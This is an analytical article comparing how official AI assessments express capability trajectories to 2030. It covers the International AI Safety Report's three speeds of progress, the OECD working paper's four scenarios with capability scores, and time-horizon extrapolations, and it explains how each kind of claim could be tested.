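# Scenario ranges and point forecasts of AI progress in official assessments

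## What scenarios, forecasts and extrapolated trends each claim

Since 2023, governments and international organisations have published assessments of how capable artificial intelligence may become by the end of the decade. These assessments cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysis. They try to describe a capability trajectory, the path that the abilities of the most advanced systems could take over a stated period. Some list several possible futures, some extend a measured trend, and some give probabilities. Each method yields a number or a range for 2030, so the results look similar, but a reader who confuses the methods will draw conclusions that the assessments don't support.

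### One quantity, written four ways

The four statements below are about the length of software task that an AI system will be able to complete in 2030. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, popularised this measure as the "time horizon". A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. At that rate, a time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

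- Point forecast: in June 2030 the best system will have a time horizon of 24 days.
- Probabilistic forecast: there is an 80% chance that the time horizon in June 2030 will lie between 2 and 100 days.
- Trend extrapolation: if the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 24 days by mid-2030.
- Scenario set: the time horizon in mid-2030 could be 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days or more than a month, depending on whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

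The point forecast and the 80% range were invented for this illustration. The other figures come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD, which does policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries. The paper's 24 days are 24-hour days, so they total 576 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks of a person's work.

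In the extrapolation, the horizon after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. Hobbs and colleagues start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. There are about 56 months from autumn 2025 to mid-2030, enough for eight doublings, so the horizon grows to 137 × 256 minutes, or a little over 24 days. With a doubling time of four months, there would be fourteen doublings and the horizon would be 64 times longer.

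The scenarios vary the growth rule. In the stalled scenario, the horizon stops growing at twice its 2025 level. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in the fast scenario, each takes 10% less time. The middle figure of 24 days is the same as in the extrapolation and the invented point forecast, but the claim attached to it differs each time.

### What would prove each one wrong

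A point forecast is the easiest of these claims to prove wrong. If it gives a time horizon for June 2030, someone can measure the time horizon then and compare. Since an exact match is very unlikely, the forecaster has to specify in advance which test to use and how close counts as correct. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, records that the best systems of 2025 managed software tasks of just over two hours at 50% success but only 25-minute tasks at 80%. A forecast that leaves out the success rate is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about five.

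What a forecast claims also depends on which tasks it covers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November 2026 update of METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. That failure isn't evidence against a forecast about software tasks that a computer can check, but success on those tasks wouldn't confirm a forecast about everything an engineer does.

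Probabilistic forecasts are harder to refute, because a single outcome rarely settles whether they were right. If a forecaster gives 80% to a horizon between 2 and 100 days in June 2030 and it turns out to be one day, she had still left 20% for results outside that range. A record of many such forecasts can show her wrong, since about eight in ten of her ranges should contain the result. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who gives 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Each question about 2030 will have only one result, so the record has to come from other questions with earlier dates.

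An extrapolation is conditional, which makes it odd to test. If the doubling time stays at seven months, the horizon will, by arithmetic, be 24 days in mid-2030. That statement remains true if the doubling time changes, but it no longer applies. Evidence can still count against the suggestion that the condition is reasonable to plan around, and it can do so in two ways.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the past trend. It reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, part of the fast growth in the historical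 curve came from a range where longer tasks were barely harder, and systems have already passed that range.

The evidence on whether the rate of AI progress has changed points both ways. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures from the British Government Office for Science, cites METR's estimate that, as of February 2026, AI could complete 12-hour tasks with about 50% success. If task length had doubled every seven months from 137 minutes, AI would have reached that level around the beginning of 2027, so it reached it roughly a year early. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a later METR study conducted inside the AI company Anthropic. The study concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered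 most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The writer Ramez Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI uses its own systems. He finds that the length of the real research tasks those systems complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, though, and he and METR could both be right, since he measures real work, which is messier than a benchmark.

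It is less obvious what would count as a mistake in a scenario set. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen, so it isn't refuted if that future fails to arrive. But the set does claim that every scenario in it is plausible, and evidence can bear on that. Because their evidence stopped in October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues gave 4 hours for stalled progress in 2030, a level that METR's 12 hours already exceeded in the month they published. A plateau remains possible, since progress could stall at a higher level, but the 4-hour figure is no longer plausible.

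An outcome outside the scenarios would not refute the whole set either, because Hobbs and colleagues state that their scenarios are not collectively exhaustive. A set of this kind can therefore hardly be wrong as a whole, so a critic has to ask whether it was useful.

### Lists, rankings and probabilities

Authors can publish a set of scenarios without saying how likely each one is, which leaves the set unweighted. Ranking the scenarios by likelihood, or giving each a probability, makes it a weighted set. A ranking doesn't show how much likelier one scenario is than another. For example, "Progress is likelier to continue than to stall" is true at odds of 51 to 49 and at odds of 99 to 1.

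Probabilities add up to 100% only if the futures they describe don't overlap and leave no gaps, which is rarely true of scenarios. GO-Science describes its own five as "not mutually exclusive", since the real future may mix them or pass from one into another. To put probabilities on the task-length figures, someone would first have to turn the four figures into ranges, for instance under one day, one to ten days, ten days to a month, and over a month. One reader could then give these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and another 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%. Both are consistent with the published figures, yet they differ tenfold on the chance of a horizon over a month. Giving each range 25% would also add a forecast that the unweighted scenarios don't contain.

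The distinction between scenarios and forecasts can blur in practice. Hobbs and colleagues write that probabilities "are not assigned", and GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work. But the OECD paper also reports that the experts consulted expected levels of performance in line with slowing or continuing progress, which roughly ranks the two middle scenarios above the extremes. This ranking rests on a small group (the paper lists nine interviewees), all of whom thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Climate researchers have disputed for a quarter of a century whether official bodies should publish probabilities for their scenarios.

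A range without probabilities also differs from a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repetitions. Infobae's account of the Anthropic study contains both kinds of range. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "about twice", with a warning that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae gives no percentage for that range.

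The interval covers fewer sources of uncertainty than the looser range, though it looks more rigorous. It reflects the statistical noise in one index but leaves out the possibility, which METR itself raised, that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. The looser range can allow for such doubts, but nobody can say how often ranges of this sort should turn out right. The OECD's span, from 4 hours to more than a month, is looser still. It has no upper limit and no stated probability of containing the result, and its midpoint is not a best guess.

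### Why forecasters of AI speak of deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or on the full list of outcomes. With two dice, by contrast, everyone agrees on the possible totals and the chance of each. GO-Science gives deep uncertainty as the reason for using scenarios, and adds that more data or calculation cannot resolve it. That claim is too strong for the quantity discussed here, since a measurement ruled out one of the OECD's figures. But measurements haven't brought experts to agree on what comes next. Bengio and colleagues find "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely.

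The disagreement starts with inputs such as compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that find this growth could continue until around 2030. Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity supply to start limiting growth at about that date, with a wide margin of error in either direction.

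Data is scarcer. The public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) of high-quality text, and the largest training sets already approach that. Developers can add images and video, or train on model-generated data. Training on model-generated data works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but it is unclear how well it will work elsewhere.

Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by an estimated factor of two to six each year. Over the five years to 2030, the low end compounds to 32-fold and the high end to nearly 7,800-fold, so even a modest disagreement about the annual rate leads to a very large difference in the total.

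Money and policy are even harder to model. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, a leading training run cost about $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply. Governments control chip exports and access to power and water; Google stopped building a data centre in Chile after concerns about its water use. Governments are also the audience for these assessments, so an assessment that influences them may change the path it describes. GO-Science deals with this by leaving British policy out of its scenarios, so that officials can test policies against them.

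Some experts also expect AI systems to speed up AI research, which would change several of these inputs at once. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance of six years of progress happening in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong prediction records. Deep uncertainty arises because these estimates differ and there is no agreed way to decide which one a government should use.

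### Who issues official assessments

Which of these statements a report can make depends partly on what kind of document it is. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing in this field to a consensus report, in which a broad group sets out what the evidence supports and where experts differ. More than 30 people write it, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations gives only technical feedback on drafts. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. Such a group will probably find it easier to agree that four scenarios are plausible than to agree on the probability of each.

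The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to the UN, its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They present their findings to governments but have no power to regulate.

A working paper represents the views of fewer people. Hobbs and colleagues published theirs as preliminary research to prompt discussion, with a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. National science offices are closer to government decision-makers. GO-Science worked with two other parts of the British government and hopes every department will use its scenarios as a shared baseline, but it labels the document "not a statement of policy".

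Intelligence assessments give decision-makers a security agency's own judgement, often about what an adversary will do. The evidence may be secret, so outside readers usually can't check it. Analysts are expected to say how likely a development is, and British agencies tie words such as "likely" to fixed probability ranges.

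## The 2025 International AI Safety Report and its three possible speeds

The *International AI Safety Report* had two versions before the 2026 edition. A group of 75 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024 (Bengio, 2024). A group of 96 published the first full edition in January 2025 (Bengio, 2025). Both groups wrote that the capabilities of general-purpose AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

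### What the two versions claim

The full edition kept the interim report's three speeds but made a broader claim about them. Bengio's interim report said that experts disagreed on what to expect "even in the near future" and "variously support the possibility" of each speed. The full edition changed the period to "the coming months and years" and added that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". Progress can't be both slow and extremely rapid over the same period, so "support" can only mean that there was some evidence for each speed.

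Neither version of the International AI Safety Report defines the speeds. They give no test score, task length or date that would separate rapid from extremely rapid progress, and no year in which the period ends. The chapter on future capabilities projects the computing power used for training up to 2030, but the report calls it unclear how much this would improve what the systems can do.

The interim report gives slightly more information about likelihood than the 2025 report. Its summary records that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely", but it doesn't state how many held each view. The matching line in the 2025 key findings omits these opinions, and the chapter on future capabilities doesn't rank the speeds by likelihood.

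### Evidence for slow progress

The International AI Safety Report groups its evidence by driver of progress, such as compute and algorithms, so readers have to work out which findings support which speed.

Progress could be slow if data, power, chips or money run short. Training sets had been growing about tenfold every three years, and at that rate they would use up the human-written text on the internet by 2030. The largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and a chip factory takes three to five years to build. The interim report estimated that large technology companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than their latest ones, but that financing growth beyond that might be harder.

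Most of these limits, however, were still some way off. The report relied heavily on Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who estimated that by 2030 chip production could support training runs 100,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That is ten times what the existing trend requires. One company had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply. Images, video and other data might support runs a thousand to ten million times larger than GPT-4's, a range too wide to settle much. The report concluded that growth at the current pace was "likely feasible" until about 2030 and would probably become infeasible after that. The input limits are therefore a weak argument for slow progress in the coming months and years.

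A stronger argument is that extra compute might stop producing useful abilities. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance, usually at predicting the next word of a text. These laws have held while compute grew between a million-fold and a billion-fold. But researchers found them by observation and didn't derive them from any principle, so they may not continue to hold. Even if they do, a model that predicts the next word better may not be better at doing a job.

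Test scores have a similar problem. Some models had seen the answers during training. Others failed in ways that people don't. When researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model fell by 17.5%. Sceptics conclude that current systems rely on memorised patterns and lack common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. According to the report, fixing this could take many years if it requires a conceptual breakthrough.

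The evidence on whether AI systems reason or memorise is mixed. They have reached medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science, on problems whose solutions were not in their training data. As Bengio and his co-authors point out, a model can memorise some things and reason about others.

### Evidence for faster progress

The case for rapid progress rests largely on trends that researchers had already measured. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of language performance roughly every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. If both figures are right, effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. The algorithmic figure is less certain. The interim report put it at 1.5 to 3, which would make the combined factor anywhere from 6 to 12.

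A newer way to improve performance was to let a trained model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of intermediate steps and tries several approaches. It scored 94.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems where the best systems of 2021 scored about 5%. Two research groups found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of this extra compute. Each further gain of the same size therefore multiplies the compute needed, which makes the method increasingly expensive.

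Extremely rapid progress would probably require AI to speed up AI research, although the report doesn't tie that speed to any single driver. Developers were already using language models to write code, select training data and help design chips. Wijk and colleagues (2024) gave AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the same open-ended research engineering problems as human experts. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the humans did better when both had eight hours or more. This matters because engineering takes up the largest share of time in AI research, but the report found little study of how AI's help with engineering affects the overall pace. It also cites a statistical analysis of past benchmark results suggesting that sudden large jumps are unlikely, though possible.

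On this evidence, rapid progress had the best support for the first year or two. Its drivers were already at work and most of the physical limits were years away, while nobody had yet measured an acceleration caused by AI-assisted research. The report did not draw that conclusion, partly because of the rules it was written under.

### How the authors handled disagreement

The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* tells the Chair to seek consensus among the report's advisory panel. If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted. A separate UK government page, *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), says the report should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees and present that debate objectively.

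An annex to the interim version notes the views of only one panel member. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland found the report's tone "excessively negative" and asked for more on human rights and on the effects of AI on society, but he didn't object to the three speeds. The full edition has no such annex. It says its authors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but doesn't disclose who expected which speed, or whether the 96 were split in the same way as experts elsewhere.

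The International AI Safety Report explains that experts disagree about whether more resources and refinements of existing techniques will overcome the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, and it gives the arguments on each side. But it doesn't count how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell a common view from a rare one.

### The Chair's note on o3

The evidence cutoff for the report was 5 December 2024. Between then and the report's publication in January, OpenAI published early test results for its unreleased model o3. Bengio wrote in a note at the front of the report that o3 had clearly outperformed all earlier models on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, he wrote, it had achieved what many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

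Bengio took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". That makes slow progress less likely, but he kept it in the range. The key finding still reads "anything from slow to extremely rapid", with a footnote referring readers to his note. He had reason to be cautious because nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world work. Sceptics doubted that high test scores translate into practical ability, and further high scores could not resolve that doubt.

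o3 did weaken one argument for slow progress, namely that progress would stall if larger training runs stopped paying off. It suggested that compute spent while answering could make up some of the difference. The cost of that compute remained an obstacle, but Bengio pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were bringing it down.

The episode also shows how easily new results can fit within a range this wide. A result that surprised the Chair still fell inside it, so the published finding didn't have to change. Readers who skipped his note would not have learned that his expectations had shifted.

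### The First Key Update of October 2025

*International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter document, followed nine months later. In his foreword Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes possible within months and sometimes weeks. The first report had been out of date on the day it appeared, as the o3 note showed.

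Much of the new evidence pointed to fast progress. Several models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year.

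Bengio and colleagues also cited new evidence that supports the sceptics. One analysis of SWE-bench Verified found that models could reproduce up to 35% of the text of its problems word for word, which suggests they had memorised some of the problems. In a simulated software firm, the best AI agents completed 30% of 175 workplace tasks. In a test of open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. A controlled study found that 16 experienced developers, working on large codebases they knew well, took 19% longer when they used AI tools.

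The update adds data but does not revise the range, and it does not repeat, drop or rank any of the three speeds. It does change the explanation of where progress comes from. According to the update, many of the biggest gains of the previous year came less from building larger models than from training that rewards correct answers, applied after a model's initial training, and from longer computation when the model answers. That weakens any forecast that depends only on the size of training runs.

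In the new data, the time horizon grew from 18 minutes to two hours in twelve months, doubling about every four and a half months. Because the report does not define "rapid" or "extremely rapid" progress, people who had expected either one could claim to have been right.

On the day of the update, Bengio and its two lead writers went further in an opinion piece for the news site Transformer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), they argue that AI capabilities are "more likely to continue improving than to plateau", because the recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggests that developers have more techniques to find. This is a likelihood judgement, but it doesn't rank slow progress against rapid, since both are improvement and a plateau was never one of the three speeds. The three writers may have felt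 freer in an opinion piece than in a document backed by 30 countries.

### What a minister could do with three speeds

A minister who read in January 2025 that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid could check her plans for hidden assumptions about speed. A law that takes three years to pass and lists dangerous AI abilities by name may work if progress is slow, but would be out of date by the time it passes if progress is extremely rapid. She could hire people who know how to test new models, since they will be useful at any speed. She could also prepare measures that take effect only when certain evidence appears. The International AI Safety Report describes companies and governments building early warning systems of this kind. It cites cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year, as an example of how quickly a problem can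 appear.

The report's three speeds don't help a minister decide on an expensive measure that pays off at only one of them. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of harm if progress is extremely rapid, but none otherwise. On average it is worth the money if the chance of extremely rapid progress is above 10%. A minister who puts that chance at 2% would reject the programme and a successor who puts it at 30% would fund it, though both estimates are consistent with the report.

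The authors could reply that nobody knows the number. The interim version states that no agreed method exists for predicting the pace of progress, and a figure from such a divided group might have been little more than the Chair's own opinion. They could add that they deliberately left out the effects of regulation on the pace, much as GO-Science later left out British policy. They also saw their job as informing policy without recommending any, and left policymakers to decide how cautious to be.

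That is a good reason to withhold probabilities for the three speeds, but a less convincing reason to give so little else. The 2025 report calls continued growth in compute "likely feasible", and the Key Update repeats a British cyber security forecast stated with 95–100% confidence, so likelihoods were not ruled out altogether. The report could have included a poll of its 96 contributors on which speed each expected, with a warning that it showed only their own views. It could also have defined each speed by something measurable, which requires no view about which is likelier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly does this by using the OECD's four scenarios, which attach a level of performance to each path.

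## The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030

The OECD's scenarios give officials more detail than three undefined speeds of progress. Hobbs and colleagues published them on 3 February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025. They describe the most capable AI systems of mid-2030 in four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. For each future, they say what the systems can do and what could lead to that future, and score the systems on nine abilities.

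### How the authors built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues first reviewed research on how fast AI was improving and why. They then picked out the open questions that matter most for progress up to 2030, some about compute, data and electricity, and others about whether current methods will keep working.

It is unclear, for example, how much developers still gain by enlarging pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of text. In a 2025 public ranking, users preferred an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a bigger model whose output cost 15 times as much. But GPT-4.5 did substantially better than earlier models on a range of tests, and users may have been judging partly on tone.

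Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Nobody knows how far its gains in mathematics and coding carry over to other work. The compute for this training was growing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2026 it would catch up with the total compute available for training, and could then grow only about fourfold a year.

They were also unsure how much AI would speed up its own development. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that coding assistants helped developers complete 26% more tasks in the same time, but the controlled study cited in the First Key Update found that the tools slowed experienced developers down.

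Nine experts answered these questions in interviews. Eight worked at universities and the ninth at the British government's AI Security Institute, so none worked at the companies that build the leading models. The draft scenarios were revised after a review by the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. By 2024 that group had already surveyed its members and run scenario exercises on desirable and undesirable futures (OECD, 2024). Nine national delegations, including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, also contributed.

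The task lengths for 2030 came from extending measured trends. Hobbs and colleagues use them as a supplement to make the scenarios more concrete, but base the scenarios mainly on the literature, the open questions and the interviews.

### What happens in each scenario

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though they are easier to use and more widely used. They quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they still hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. People have to write detailed instructions, supply the background and check the results. The systems lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, so they can't work independently for long.

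This scenario could happen if current methods hit a limit and nobody finds a replacement as important as the transformer, the 2017 design that made modern language models possible. Public caution, government policy or a collapse in investment could also cause it. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

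If progress slows, AI systems handle well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. Their answers are usually reliable, and on many tasks they make mistakes about as often as people. They can reason like a researcher about structured problems in mathematics and science. People still define the tasks, provide guidance and review important decisions. The systems are poor at learning new skills after release, and robots mostly work in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses.

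For this to happen, larger models and more reasoning training must keep improving AI, but by less than developers hoped, making investors less willing to fund the next increase. The OECD paper compares this to antibiotics, which were discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then more slowly as the easy finds ran out. As evidence against a slowdown, the paper cites a projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. Part of that money may pay for running existing models, so it is weak evidence about future ones.

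If progress continues, AI systems complete many entirely digital professional tasks that take a person about a month, and do so very reliably. People set the goals and limits, and the systems decide how to proceed within them, including when to contact others. The systems learn on the job to some extent, through better records and regular automatic retraining. Robots manage some complex tasks outside factories, but AI systems remain noticeably weaker in the physical world and in complicated social situations.

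Compute and data must keep growing without serious obstacles until 2030, or new algorithms must make up for the shortfall. Developers must also overcome many current weaknesses in memory, planning and solving unfamiliar problems. The comparison is with Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities. They pursue broad goals and revise them when circumstances change, with very high reliability and about as much autonomy as a person. They also keep learning as they work. Robots do complex jobs in many industries but largely lag behind people, except in roles they were built for.

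This scenario requires scaling to keep producing gains, researchers to make new breakthroughs, and AI to contribute more and more to its own development. The cost of DNA sequencing fell in a similar way between 2000 and 2020, as new techniques replaced old ones. But even very good AI researchers might have to wait for electricity or for computers to run their experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find.

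These historical comparisons show what each path looks like, but they are not evidence of which one AI will follow, because each example was chosen after its outcome was known.

Government policy is among the possible causes of all four scenarios. This makes them hard to use for testing policies, because an official who assumes that progress stalls may already be assuming the effect of the rule she wants to test.

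### How the scores work

The scores come from the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD developed over five years to compare AI with human abilities. It worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and another 25 researchers reviewed the results. In June 2025 the OECD released the indicators as a beta version that it expected to correct. It left out a draft scale for consciousness, which its technical volume describes.

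Each of the nine abilities has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers things AI mastered long ago, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The experts relied on formal tests where good ones existed, and more on judgement for abilities such as creativity and social interaction, where they had few tests.

Hobbs and colleagues start from the ratings that the experts gave the best systems of November 2024. They call the scores for 2030 "hypothetical" and give no formula for deriving them, so the scores are their own judgements.

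| Ability | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
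| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The levels mark differences in kind, so a 3 does not mean 60% of human ability, and there is no reason to think the step from 2 to 3 is as hard as the step from 4 to 5. According to the OECD, the experts who built the scales put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones, which is why the ratings for 2024 are all 2 or 3.

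### Problem solving in all four scenarios

Problem solving is a useful example because its score differs in each scenario. Suppose a hospital keeps running out of beds. The hospital is invented, but the levels follow the OECD's descriptions.

If progress stalls, the best system in 2030 is at level 2, meaning it can solve problems that someone has already stated in the terms of a professional field. For example, if an analyst gives it a hospital's number of beds, arrival rate and average stay, it can work out when the wards will fill up and how a change would affect them.

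If progress slows, the score is 3. The ward manager can describe the problem in ordinary language, and the system turns her description into a model and solves it. It can also reason about what the people involved know and intend.

If progress continues, the best systems are at level 4 and can identify problems without being asked. For example, a system that follows the work on a hospital ward could identify that patients are waiting to go home because doctors and pharmacists each expect the other to act first, and then develop a way to fix this.

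If progress accelerates, the system reaches level 5 and can deal with the shortage even when it is linked to other problems, such as a lack of care homes and a dispute over working hours. It combines medicine, law and management, and it can persuade people and settle conflicts.

The example makes the steps look tidier than they are. The level 2 rating for 2024 belongs to symbolic systems, which follow explicit logical rules and are better than people at narrow tasks such as planning deliveries. Language models could already take in a problem described in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but they were so error-prone that the experts put them at about level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve. A language model could therefore improve from level 1 to level 2 without changing the score in the table.

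The starting point is also out of date. The stalled scenario is about systems like those of 2025, but its scores describe systems of November 2024, when the most advanced reasoning model the experts considered was a preview of OpenAI's o1. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 article by the team behind the indicators, acknowledges that the ratings need updating for the systems of 2025. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, and Hobbs and colleagues used the old ratings. Some scores in the stalled column may therefore be too low even for systems that existed when they wrote.

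The OECD's rule for awarding a level is also inconsistent. One chapter of the indicators report requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably, while another says a rating means AI can simulate "all aspects" up to that level. Language models received a 3 for language because they met most of the description, although they hallucinated and could not learn as they went along. Under the stricter rule they would probably have received a 2. The scenarios in which progress stalls and slows also differ by one level in language, so the choice of rule matters as much as the choice between those scenarios.

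### What "plausible" means

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but never define the word. In practice they use it for any future that the evidence is "insufficient to discount", so a scenario could qualify with a 2% chance or a 60% chance. They apply it both to a variant in which AI far exceeds human ability and to one in which it barely improves.

The OECD doesn't give probabilities for the scenarios because the open questions make it hard to assign any. The experts agreed that their own predictions deserved little confidence, and their disagreements don't fit neatly into the four scenarios. Some expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but thought that AI would reach the level of the accelerating scenario in later decades. Others doubted that it would match people even then.

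The interviews couldn't have produced probabilities, because none of the eight questions was about how likely an outcome was. The questions included what peak performance the experts expected by 2030, what evidence supported their view, and when, if ever, AI would exceed people at most abilities. Asking for percentages would have shown whether the nine experts disagreed about the most likely path or only about the extremes.

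The text still contains some judgements about likelihood. In arguing against a stall, Hobbs and colleagues write that some useful new algorithms are "likely" by 2030 and that more scaling is "likely" to bring at least small improvements. If both are true, a complete halt is improbable. Their strongest objection to continued progress is only that current weaknesses "may prove difficult to resolve". This suggests they think a complete stall is less likely than continued progress, although they don't rank the two.

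The OECD assigns no likelihood to the growth rates behind the task lengths either. If the first doubling in the accelerating scenario takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months in total. Counting from October 2025, the formula therefore gives an infinite time horizon by August 2031. It gives about ten years for mid-2030, but the authors report only "more than a month" because they don't trust the measure beyond that length.

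They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. The 2030 date therefore follows from the rate they chose and is not an estimate of when AI will reach human level.

### Citing a working paper

The claim that "the OECD expects AI to reach human level by 2030" would be wrong because, as this is a working paper, the OECD and its members have not endorsed the scenarios, and because Hobbs and colleagues state that the scenarios are not predictions. An accurate citation names the authors or calls the document an OECD working paper, and mentions that it gives four scenarios.

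The paper's own wording makes the mistake easy, because a sentence in its executive summary begins "The OECD has developed expert and evidence informed scenarios". National delegations also commented on the paper, which makes it look more official than it is, but commenting on a paper does not amount to approving it.

According to its OECD web page, the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the four scenarios. People who worked on the report also influenced the paper. The report's Chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and they thank members of its writing team, including lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Because of these links, the two documents shouldn't be counted as independent assessments.

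### Uneven progress

AI systems improve faster in some abilities than in others. The four main scenarios differ in the overall pace of progress but assume that these relative rates stay as they are now. Every score in the table therefore stays the same or rises from one scenario to the next, and the two physical abilities, manipulation and robotic intelligence, never score higher than any of the others.

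Task lengths vary widely within a single scenario. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 can answer science questions that take an expert a day, but can only do computer tasks that take a person three minutes. If it slows, they can solve mathematics problems that take 17 days and navigate websites for an hour. Cars go about a day without human help whether progress continues or accelerates, because that duration has been doubling only every 20 months.

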